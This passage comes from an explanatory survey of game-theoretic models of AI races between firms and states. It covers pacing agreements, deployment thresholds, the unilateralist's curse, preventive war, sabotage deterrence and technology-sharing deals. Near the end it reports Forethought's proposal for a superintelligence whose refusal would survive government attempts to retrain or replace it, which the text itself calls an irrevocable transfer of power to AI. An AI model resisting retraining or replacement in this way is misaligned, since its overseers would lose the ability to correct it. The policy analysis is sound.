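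The thresholds are low because the technology is so dangerous that a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. Even with instant detection, trust has to be at least 4.7%. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the minimum would be 13%. The example is better evidence that faster detection can backfire than it is of how much trust real companies would need.

While both firms are still racing, they also can't learn each other's intentions from detection alone. A rational firm that is waiting for proof before it stops looks exactly like one that will never stop, so a rival's continued development is weaker evidence of hostility than it may seem.

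### What rivals could check in 2026

The lag in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents the gap between the models that AI companies use internally and those they have released. The paper takes this gap from a May 2026 report by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's report assesses the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, which casts doubt on the assumption that a model is harmless until its release. If internal models are dangerous, a secret race exposes the rival to danger before it can respond. The race also exposes the racing firm sooner, which makes a breach less attractive.

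Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by having an outside body such as METR place an "embedded evaluator" in the company. The evaluator could learn of a breach of an agreed pace long before a rival saw a new product. It could also tell rivals that the company was keeping to that pace without publishing detailed test results. Rivals would then have the information that supports pacing but learn less about how close the companies are to each other. Knowing how close they are can make a decisive race more dangerous.

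Rival states are less likely to admit each other's evaluators, so they would have to rely more on outside observation. Large training runs need many advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and both are hard to hide completely. Counting a country's chips helps rivals estimate the most computing it can do, but doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Better algorithms can also raise capability without more chips. Records of what the chips computed would reveal more, but a company would want to protect the secrets in them. Chip counts alone are therefore not enough for pacing in the models, which depends on knowing a rival's actual speed rather than its maximum.

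Many people in the industry think the tools for such checks still need work. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. None of these models shows whether such tools would work, how much they would cost or how often they would be wrong.

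A false alarm sets off a grim trigger just as a real breach does. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, a unit of time is 30 years and detection is immediate. If false alarms occur once every ten years on average, the value of pacing falls from 0.400 to 0.370, which removes more than half of its advantage over racing. A modeller who adds inspections to a game should include their error rate as well as their speed, and let firms investigate an alarm before responding.

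## Modelling the decision to deploy

After building a system, a developer has to decide when to deploy it, even if the developer already uses it internally. Waiting gives the developer time to learn how the system fails and to make it safer, but a rival may deploy first.

Suppose deploying a system costs 1 and brings in 3 if the system is safe, while a disaster costs 10. After five years of safety research the system is 80% likely to be safe, and each further year cuts the remaining risk by a little over a quarter. Deploying at that point has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −0.6. A developer with no rivals, discounting at 10% a year, would do best to wait about five more years, until the chance of safety reached 96%. If a disaster cost 20, the developer would wait about seven.

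A sole developer waits longer to deploy if the possible disaster is worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that this may not be true of developers in a race.

### Two thresholds

In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI first. V is the value of AGI if it is safe, S is the follower's share of that value, and π is the chance that it is safe. D is the loss each state suffers in a disaster, and I is the leader's cost of deploying. Their expected payoffs are:

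leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both states bear the expected disaster loss, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better if (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, which gives the *preemption threshold*:

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

If nobody deploys, each state gets 0. Leading is better than that only above the *survival threshold*, where the disaster loss does count:

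V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

With I = 1, S = 0.1, π = 0.8 and D = 10, the thresholds are about 1.56 and 4.17. At V = 3, the leader's expected payoff is −0.84 and the follower's is −1.76. Each state would rather lead than follow, so each rushes to deploy despite expecting a loss. If V rises gradually, the race ends sooner, when V reaches 1.56 and both states have an expected payoff of −1.88.

Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), which proposes a fee on deals between developers, corrects an algebra error in Tan's condition for the region to exist. Under the corrected condition, the region exists whenever D is greater than IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), which is only 0.625 in this example.

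Even a leader that deploys only above the survival threshold may deploy too early for the two states' combined interest, because it counts its own disaster loss but not the follower's. If it counted both losses and both shares of the value, it would wait until V reached 6.25.

### When a worse disaster fails to deter

Doubling D to 20 raises the survival threshold to 6.94 and leaves the preemption threshold at 1.56. If a state would suffer the disaster even after letting its rival go first, a larger disaster gives it no more reason to wait. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

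The contrast depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will accelerate by default, which leaves a state to choose between leading and following. If the rival might also wait, a third outcome is possible, in which neither state deploys and both get 0. The last column of the table shows the minimum probability a state must assign to its rival deploying for deploying first to be the better choice.

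| Disaster loss D | Leader's payoff at V = 3 | Follower's payoff at V = 3 | Deploy first if the rival is at least this likely to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.84 | −1.76 | 48% |
| 20 | −2.84 | −3.76 | 76% |
| 100 | −18.84 | −19.76 | 95% |

The leader's payoff is always 0.92 higher than the follower's, as Tan's argument requires. But a larger D deters any state that isn't sure its rival will deploy. Between the two thresholds the game is a stag hunt, and a pause could hold without any change in the payoffs if both sides trusted it. Tan's doubts about voluntary pauses are more justified above the survival threshold, where a state gains by deploying even if its rival waits.

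The cancellation also requires that states learn nothing about safety by waiting. Tan's model includes a formula for safety learning, but the thresholds compare leading and following at the same moment. Suppose the rival is certain to deploy eventually, and its system becomes safer at the rate in the opening example. Ignoring discounting, with D = 10 and V = 3, following later is better than leading now if the rival will take at least 22 months to deploy. With D = 20, ten months is enough. A worse disaster therefore makes a state more willing to wait for a rival that is months behind.

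Tan makes a related point about monitoring. A leader that can verify that its rival is far from deployment can put safety first. As the leader nears deployment, however, the same monitoring may alarm the laggard into deploying an unsafe system in self-defence.

The two systems must also be equally safe. If a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, leading has an extra benefit of D times the difference in safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example, a state that puts its own system's safety at 80% and its rival's at 70% prefers leading to following at any positive V. The most worried developer can then be in the greatest hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Two developers can each believe that their own system is safer, though at least one must be wrong. With the figures in the example reversed, the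 state would lead only if V were above 3.6, and this threshold rises with D.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited accident that shows how bad a disaster could be, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. That follows if the accident changes only the states' estimate of D. But an accident could also show them that their systems are less safe than they thought. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the preemption threshold would double to 3.1, and at V = 3 neither state would want to lead.

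### Whether the leader or the laggard takes the risk

In Tan's model, the two states are equally advanced. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), one state can be ahead, and both can learn while they wait. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. In each period it either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more advanced than its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. After each period a state may move up a level, and at level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, the enmity between the states, which is less than 1.

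In a simplified case of the laggard's dilemma, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and neither will learn more before the race ends. In each period the leader deploys a cautious version, which wins 49% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time. The laggard has only a version it barely understands, which wins 39% of the time and causes a disaster 11% of the time. If both deploy, each is equally likely to end the race.

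| Enmity e | Chance that an attempt ends the race | Laggard's payoff if it stays out | Laggard's payoff if it gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 50% | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 0.3 | 12% | −0.36 | −0.64 |

In the first row the laggard gambles, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from 2% to 12%. In the second row losing isn't bad enough for the laggard to take the risk. In the third row the technology is weaker. The leader wins with 11% of its attempts and the laggard with 1%, so gambling would almost certainly fail.

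The full model gives the same pattern. The laggard is most dangerous when enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance. If it catches up, the risk can fall, because it has a cautious version of its own. When enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the laggard stays out until it catches up, so catching up raises the risk. The leader also sometimes takes more risk, to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. This is close to Tan's saviour premium, except that here the leader really is safer.

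In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when rivals' capabilities are public, the leader is most reckless in a close race. A follower can win only by scoring higher than the leader, so one that is far behind poses no threat. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a weaker system can win if it succeeds first. A modeller has to judge which of these rules for winning fits the technology before deciding whether a close race is dangerous.

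Learning how to make a technology safer can also backfire, as in the risk compensation model. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, neither state ever deploys the most powerful version it can build if that version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is between 17% and 20%, they deploy it if they draw level, and if it is below 17%, they deploy it at every stage. Reducing the danger from 21% to 19% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements reliably help only once the states are deploying their most powerful versions, which happens sooner when enmity is high.

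When the model has more than one equilibrium, these results describe the safest one, so real rivals could face more risk. Stafford and colleagues find similar patterns with three racers, and also when even level 3 carries some danger. In their model, lower enmity never raises the risk, but helping the laggard or holding it back can either raise or lower it.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous system may be released too early even if nobody is racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each estimates the value of acting, with some random error. If acting would be harmful, the harm happens when just one agent overestimates the value enough to act.

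If each of N developers has an independent chance p of wrongly judging an unsafe system safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five developers and p = 10%, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. This holds even if no developer is careless, selfish or, on average, more optimistic than the others.

Tan presents the saviour premium as a version of this curse, but the two have different causes. The saviour premium arises because actors think it matters who deploys. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, acting has the same value whoever does it, and the curse arises because the actor with the most optimistic judgement determines whether anyone acts.

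The 41% depends on the developers' errors being independent. Developers that use the same tests, or share a mistaken theory of what makes a system safe, tend to make the same errors. If all five always made the same judgement, they would release an unsafe system 10% of the time, the same as a single developer. The middle column of the table shows the case where they all rely on one shared test half the time and judge independently otherwise.

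| Who decides | Independent judgements | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| A majority of the five must agree | 1% | 5% | 10% |

When developers' judgements are correlated, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but so is the protection from a majority vote, one of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues suggest. A vote almost eliminates the danger when judgements are independent and has no effect when they are identical. Five companies that all pass a system on the same benchmark therefore provide little more reassurance than one. Requiring every developer's consent creates the opposite problem to letting any one of them act, because safe systems can be blocked by mistake. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe system, they block it 41% of the time.

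Developers who understand the problem can reduce it without a vote. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of agents able to act. In their example, the threshold is 0.54 times the typical error in an estimate when there are two agents, and equal to the typical error when there are four.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this reasoning further. A developer's choice matters only if nobody else releases the system, so the developer should consider what it would believe in that case. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of five developers judges correctly 90% of the time. If four judged it unsafe, the fifth, having judged it safe, should put the chance that it is safe at about one in 730. But if every developer therefore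 held back regardless of its own judgement, the fact that nobody had released the system would not be evidence that it was unsafe, and a developer that judged it safe would again have reason to trust that judgement.

The post resolves this with an equilibrium in which optimists release only some of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each optimist in this example releases about half the time. The chance of releasing an unsafe system falls from 41% to 23%, and a safe system stays unreleased 5% of the time. Majority voting reduces the chance of each mistake to about 1%, so even fully rational developers have reason to consult one another.

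Real people are usually less careful than this. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers and elected policymakers. Participants generally acted alone too often, even when others might have known better. Fear of being solely responsible for a bad outcome held them back somewhat when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Both conditions seem to fit the frontier developers, but a company that fears losing a race has a reason to act that the participants didn't have, because they shared the same goals.

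Competition makes the curse harder to avoid, because a developer that stops to consult others may lose its chance to lead. It also favours developers that are more optimistic about safety. With I = 1 and S = 0.1, as in the worked example above, Tan's formula implies that a developer that thinks AGI is 90% likely to be safe prefers leading once V passes 1.39, while one that puts the chance at 70% prefers it only once V passes 1.79. If developers are equally advanced and differ only in their errors, the first to deploy is the one that most overestimates how safe the technology is.

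## Modelling bargaining, preventive war and sabotage between states

A company that falls behind in AI can speed up, wait or gamble on an unsafe release. A state in that position can also attack the leader's data centres, threaten to do so, or ask for something in return for staying behind. Models of these choices start from the older question of why states fight wars, which destroy things that both sides value, instead of agreeing in advance to roughly what the war would have decided.

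### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that a settlement both sides prefer to war exists under very broad conditions. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two states c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between

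p − c_A and p + c_B.

This is the bargaining range, and its width is the combined cost of war. If p = 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.15, any share for A between 0.35 and 0.65 is better for both states than fighting. If A is stronger, the range moves up but doesn't close.

A modeller who attributes a war between rational states to hostility or greed must therefore also explain why the states didn't reach a settlement within the bargaining range. Fearon considers three possible reasons: a state has private information that it has reason to misrepresent, a state cannot bind itself to keep its promises, or the states cannot divide what they are fighting over.

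### Private information

Suppose the follower in an AI race has to decide how much to offer the leader to avoid a war. The follower doesn't know whether the leader's new systems give the leader a 50% or an 80% chance of winning, and each side would lose 0.15 of the value at stake by fighting. A weak leader would accept 0.35, but a strong one would fight if offered less than 0.65.

If the follower offers 0.65, it keeps 0.35 for certain. If it offers 0.35, it keeps 0.65 when the leader is weak, but a strong leader fights, and the follower gets only 0.05 from the war. The low offer is better on average if the follower thinks the leader is less than 50% likely to be strong. A follower that puts the chance at 30% makes the low offer and accepts a 30% risk of war. If war costs each side 0.25 instead, the follower makes the low offer only when it puts the chance below 37.5%.

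The leader can't solve the problem by announcing its strength, because a weak leader would make the same announcement to get 0.65. It could demonstrate its systems, but showing a rival a new cyberweapon may help the rival defend against it.

In this example, war breaks out only if the leader happens to be strong, which the follower couldn't have known. *War Is in the Error Term* objects more generally that the causes in Fearon's account are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ended in war can be like explaining why a coin landed heads. A modeller can use the example to estimate how likely a crisis is to end in war, but not to predict whether a particular crisis will.

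*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that uncertainty explains long wars poorly, because the two sides should stop fighting once they have learned about each other. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Learning about an opponent can also make a state more willing to fight, as Britain became before the Second World War when it grew surer of Hitler's aims. Better information about a rival's AI could have this effect if it revealed a threat that the other state was unwilling to live with.

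### Stakes that states can't divide

Superintelligence may look indivisible, since only one state can develop it first. Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even when the stakes are indivisible, because states can draw lots for the whole prize and avoid the damage of fighting. However, it is difficult to make the loser accept the result.

In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, both countries did better with a random draw than with a war. But after the draw, the loser has nothing and its army is intact. It would rather fight than accept 0, because war would give it an average of 40 if it is the stronger country or 20 if it is the weaker. The draw therefore prevents war only if both countries can commit to accepting the result, which makes the indivisible prize a commitment problem.

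### When a shift in power leads to war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know that the promise will be worthless once power has shifted.

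Suppose the leader's AI programme will raise its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.9, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. If the follower fights now, it gets 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If it waits, the leader will be able to get 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 by fighting, so the leader won't honour any agreement that leaves the follower more than 0.25. The follower therefore fights now, even though both would prefer a binding agreement that gave the follower 0.4.

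In general, no agreement can prevent the war if

the rise in the leader's chance of winning > the follower's cost of fighting now + the leader's cost of fighting later.

Here the rise is 0.4 and the combined cost of war is 0.3. If war instead costs each side 0.25, the combined cost is 0.5 and the follower does not fight, because the leader would honour an agreement that gave the follower as much as 0.35.

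| | War costs each side 0.15 | War costs each side 0.25 | War costs 0.25 now, but the leader only 0.05 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's payoff from fighting now | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Most that the leader would leave it later | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Result | War | Peace is possible | War |

The last column is relevant to AI because the technology could reduce the leader's losses in future wars as well as help it win them, for instance by having machines do the fighting. The follower would then have more reason to attack before that happens.

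The speed of the shift matters because the leader may be able to compensate the follower in advance. In the first column, suppose the leader lets the follower have everything the two would otherwise share until the shift is complete. This is enough to prevent war if that period accounts for at least 13% of the total value. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this means the shift must take at least 17 months. If it is faster, the leader can't hand over enough in time, and the follower won't believe a promise to hand over the rest later.

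Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain two other kinds of war. One arises when attacking first brings an advantage. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, the state that strikes first has a 70% chance of winning it, and each side loses 0.15 by fighting. Each state can then expect 0.55 from striking first, and no division of the prize gives both of them that much. The other arises when the thing in dispute affects future bargaining power, as the Golan Heights did in 1967. Advanced chips are a similar case, because a state that concedes them may face a stronger opponent later.

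Powell also describes a cause of war that does not require a shift in power. If two states must each spend 0.2 on deterrence to preserve a prize worth 1, peace leaves them 0.6 to share. A war that costs each side 0.15 and removes the need for deterrence leaves 0.7. A permanent arms race can therefore be wasteful enough to make a decisive war attractive to one of the states.

### How an AI race could end in war

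AI could shift power unusually quickly if it automated AI research. The state with the best AI would then also make the fastest progress, so its lead would keep growing. A race between superpowers would then likely end with one state gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, people losing control of the technology, or a state that is falling behind attacking before it is too late. War is most likely when progress is predictable or easy to see, because the follower can then tell that it is running out of time.

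Slower progress would make the outcome harder to forecast, since economic strength, alliances and conventional forces would matter more. The danger would remain, because weaker AI might still upset nuclear deterrence or help governments manipulate foreign voters.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a US project to build superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that nuclear-armed rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race them. The second is that the project stays secret, which is unlikely given the power, chips and researchers it would need. The third is that China thinks its chances of winning the race are good enough that it need not risk an attack, but then the race would be too close to leave the United States time for safety.

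They also point out that the United States gains little from racing if China can steal the project's results, but that China may attack if it can't. If theft limits the leader's future chance of winning to 0.75 instead of 0.9, the shift falls to 0.25. In the example where war costs each side 0.15, that is below the combined cost of 0.3, so peace becomes possible. Better security could therefore make war more likely, although stolen systems could also end up with careless users.

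*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, includes opposing views on whether rapid AI development is itself dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development could shorten this period if rivals could follow one another's progress. AGI might then help governments simulate how an opponent would react to a blockade or a sanction, and so avoid misreading that opponent.

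Kreps's argument is about private information. In the example where the follower doesn't know how strong the leader is, enough openness would remove the risk of war. But in the preventive-war example nobody is uncertain, and the follower attacks because it foresees the leader growing stronger. Speed also leaves the leader less time to offer compensation. Most of the benefit Kreps hopes for comes from openness, which states could also pursue while developing AI more slowly. She grants that a state that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage.

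Kreps's argument also depends on how long the ambiguous period would last without acceleration. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, little of that period is left to shorten, and going faster mainly means taking less care over safety.

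### Would AI give a decisive military advantage?

All these arguments for preventive war assume that AI will greatly shift military power. Fearon, who also contributed to the 2025 collection, doubts that it will do so between nuclear powers. A state can safely invade a nuclear power only if it can first destroy all of that country's nuclear weapons or can stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. To destroy them, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, in an operation it could never test. To stop them, it would need defences against both missiles that change course unpredictably and bombs smuggled in by sea or land.

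A threatened state could also respond as AI improved by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or hiding weapons closer to the enemy. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is still very hard to invade, and would remain so even for an attacker with an enormous AI-driven economy.

In the preventive-war model, nuclear weapons mainly affect the cost of fighting. If a nuclear war would cost each side 0.6, the combined cost is 1.2. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so no shift in the chance of winning could make war unavoidable by itself. AI would also have to protect the leader from retaliation. Even if AI reduced the leader's future cost to zero and made its victory certain, the leader's chance of winning would rise only from 0.5 to 1. That gain of 0.5 is less than the 0.6 the follower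 would lose by starting a nuclear war today.

The argument is weaker against small attacks. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might expect to keep a limited strike with cyberweapons or conventional missiles from escalating to nuclear war. Fearon also admits that his argument would fail if an AI system could control people's minds, though he considers this fanciful. He also discusses a less extreme case, in which one state disables another's military communications without warning. He says this could greatly strengthen the attacker's conventional operations, at least for a time, but he doesn't know whether it is realistic.

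Karl Mueller's essay warns that a government that wrongly expects AI to be decisive may still attack. Suppose the follower has 0.5, would get 0.35 from a war, and would be left with 0.25 if the leader's AI proved decisive. It attacks if it thinks a decisive advantage is more than 60% likely. If a limited strike could stop the project and leave the follower with 0.45, the threshold would be 20%. Fearon's doubts may therefore be enough to rule out a major war but not sabotage.

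### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), propose that states use this threat to deter one another from seeking dominance. If a state tried, its rivals would disable its AI project, by covert cyberattack if possible and by striking its data centres if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Because they consider AI projects fairly easy to sabotage, they think MAIM already describes the superpowers' position.

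The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, while a state under MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds. Afterwards it may be too late. The threat therefore depends on whether the follower can see a bid for dominance in time (visibility), whether it can stop the project (reach), and whether the leader's response would stay limited (escalation).

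Suppose each state has a share of 0.5 now. A successful bid would raise the leader's share to 0.75, while a failed one would leave it with 0.4 because it would have wasted its investment. Leaving escalation aside, the leader is deterred only if its chance of being stopped is above 71%. A follower that detects 90% of bids and stops 80% of those it detects would stop 72% of all bids, just enough to deter the leader. If it detected only 70%, it would stop 56%, and the leader would go ahead.

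The follower must also be willing to carry out the threat. Doing nothing is worth 0.25 to it, while sabotage that works 80% of the time is worth 0.45 if there is no war. But sabotage could start a war.

| Cost of a war to the follower | Follower's payoff from war | Highest chance of escalation it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.35 | Any |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 36% |
| 5 | −4.5 | 4% |

If a war would be catastrophic, the leader may doubt that the follower would risk it. Fear of such a war could also keep the leader from retaliating, which would lower the chance of escalation. This is a game of chicken, and the payoffs alone don't determine which side backs down.

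Critics can dispute each of the three requirements. On visibility, Brundage points out the limits of chip counts described earlier. Automated research could make a bid even harder to see, because the decisive progress might happen inside data centres that had looked the same for months. Mueller adds that a target can harden or hide its facilities, which reduces the follower's reach. Sabotage may also only delay the work, since researchers keep what they have learned. If each bid has a 72% chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 63%.

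Escalation depends partly on whether the target knows who attacked. A missile strike is obvious, but the victim of a cyberattack may blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. States might also disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. A large training run for commercial use could look like one. If a follower attacked too readily, the leader would have no reason to hold back.

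Defenders of the idea can reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty. A state that has spent hundreds of billions on data centres may be unwilling to risk them in the hope that a rival will hesitate. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to make the threat safer, such as building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Brundage distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a threat to enforce agreed safety standards against a state that has clearly broken them. Agreed standards would help prevent mistaken attacks, although two states able to agree on them would depend less on sabotage.

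Work from 2026 partly supports both sides. The Iranian drones that Clancy and Naugle mention suggest that a follower may well have the reach it needs, but in Root's model the two superpowers carry out sabotage rather than only threatening it. If sabotage takes few resources and is hard to trace, a state may use it against ordinary competition as well as against a bid for dominance, in which case restraint does not protect the leader.

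Mueller discusses defences and threats, and also points out that states can discourage an attack by making peace more attractive. They could do this by being open about their projects or offering a share in the technology.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

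In this model, two states accumulate knowledge of "basic" AI, which brings each state income in every period. Research costs money, produces a discovery only some of the time, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries reaching transformative AI will take.

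Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends and both return to what they would have done without it. The leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first. The laggard gets useful technology without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

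The laggard accepts only if it is far enough behind to have a poor chance of winning. The leader offers the deal only if the laggard is close enough to worry it, or if the laggard's accidents would be costly. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, these requirements leave a single workable gap:

| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Prefers to race | Race |
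| 2 | Would share | Would stop | Deal |
| 3 or more | Prefers to race | Would stop | Race |

They call this the Goldilocks effect, but it doesn't always apply. If basic AI brings little income, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal. If it brings a lot, both states do research however large the gap between them.

The deal in the table depends on high stakes. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard is willing to stop at any gap, but the leader always refuses to share because it has less to fear from a race. Helping a laggard catch up, or holding it back with export controls, can therefore make a deal possible or impossible, depending on the size of the gap.

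The leader may not be able to pay the laggard to stay out of the race. While the laggard does no research, the gap widens and the leader has less reason to keep paying. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was five discoveries ahead. A laggard that was four behind would expect the payments to end soon and would start racing while it still had a chance. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying when it was three or four ahead, which would give the laggard reason to start even earlier. This reasoning can repeat until neither side would keep to the deal even at the start. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and continue its research.

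Sharing avoids this because the laggard keeps up well enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. In the preventive-war model's terms, sharing prevents the shift in power that makes promises worthless. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works but payment fails when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far off. The reverse holds in other cases, such as when discoveries are slow enough for the laggard to expect many years of income.

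Some of these deals can hold without inspections. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. It may still keep to the deal if research is expensive, accidents would reveal the research, and the laggard will get the leader's discoveries anyway. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one piece of knowledge at a time, on a fixed schedule. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

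The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is Stafford and Trager's main historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to prohibit transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons, including several that could have built a bomb within years, objected to a treaty that gave them nothing in return. The final 1968 text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now make nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

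It is harder to show that the technology persuaded these countries to forgo nuclear weapons, because many of them also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Some studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The treaty is good evidence that potential rivals will demand technology in exchange for restraint, but weaker evidence that giving it to them is safe.

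A further problem for AI is deciding what to share. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the 2025 collection, argue that civilian and military AI are often nearly identical, which makes ordinary arms control very difficult. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that would make the two distinguishable. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence, because they expect that a project to build it would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. If they are wrong, a leader that shares "basic" AI may help the laggard build what the deal forbids.

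The model also leaves out war. Under the deal, the laggard accepts that the leader will reach transformative AI first, and the game then ends with the laggard taking a fixed loss. A real laggard could attack as the leader got close. Keeping the gap in basic AI constant doesn't prevent the sudden shift in power at the end, so a nuclear-armed laggard might also want guarantees about what the leader could do after winning. Stafford and Trager list conflict and sabotage among the possible extensions to their model.

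### What smaller powers can bargain with

Countries that can't compete for superintelligence could ally with a superpower and hope that it wins safely, but even a safe win would leave them with no protection from their ally. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should instead demand continued access to the best American systems in return for helping the United States to stay ahead of China.

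The strongest thing some smaller powers can offer is their place in the chip supply chain. The most advanced chips depend on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. They could also host data centres for American companies, buy those companies' services, invest in them or support US foreign policy.

How much they can ask for depends on what they would do if the United States refused. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to the United States, and its chance of winning is 70% with their chips and 50% if they supply neither side. Their cooperation is then worth 0.2 to the United States. If they would supply China instead, reducing the US chance to 30%, their cooperation is worth 0.4. Forethought therefore advises them to make siding with China a credible option, though it acknowledges that their politicians are currently far from considering selling chips to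 China instead of the United States.

The threat works only if the suppliers would be willing to carry it out. A country that relies on American troops for its defence might lose more by changing sides than by losing access to AI. The suppliers would also have to act together, since any one of them could profit by selling to the United States while the others refused to.

Allies that supply chips to the United States also face the commitment problem that leads to preventive war. Once the United States has superintelligence, it may no longer need their chips, and it could then cut them off. Forethought suggests that allies could demand kill switches on American data centres, to destroy the centres if the United States broke the agreement. The threat of sabotage would act as a deterrent, and because the United States would have agreed to the switches, allies wouldn't need to find their own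 way to reach the centres. But the United States would have to accept the risk of an ally using a switch by mistake, and the allies would have to trust that a superintelligence couldn't disable the switches.

Forethought also proposes building superintelligence that refuses to help anyone attack or subjugate other countries. To be binding, this refusal would have to survive any attempt by the US government to retrain or replace the system. Forethought admits that this would transfer power to AI largely irrevocably, which Americans might well consider insane, and that other countries would find the refusal very hard to verify. It expects smaller powers to have less influence over such decisions the longer they wait, because the United States will need them less as its lead grows.

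## Modelling conflict between AI systems that bargain

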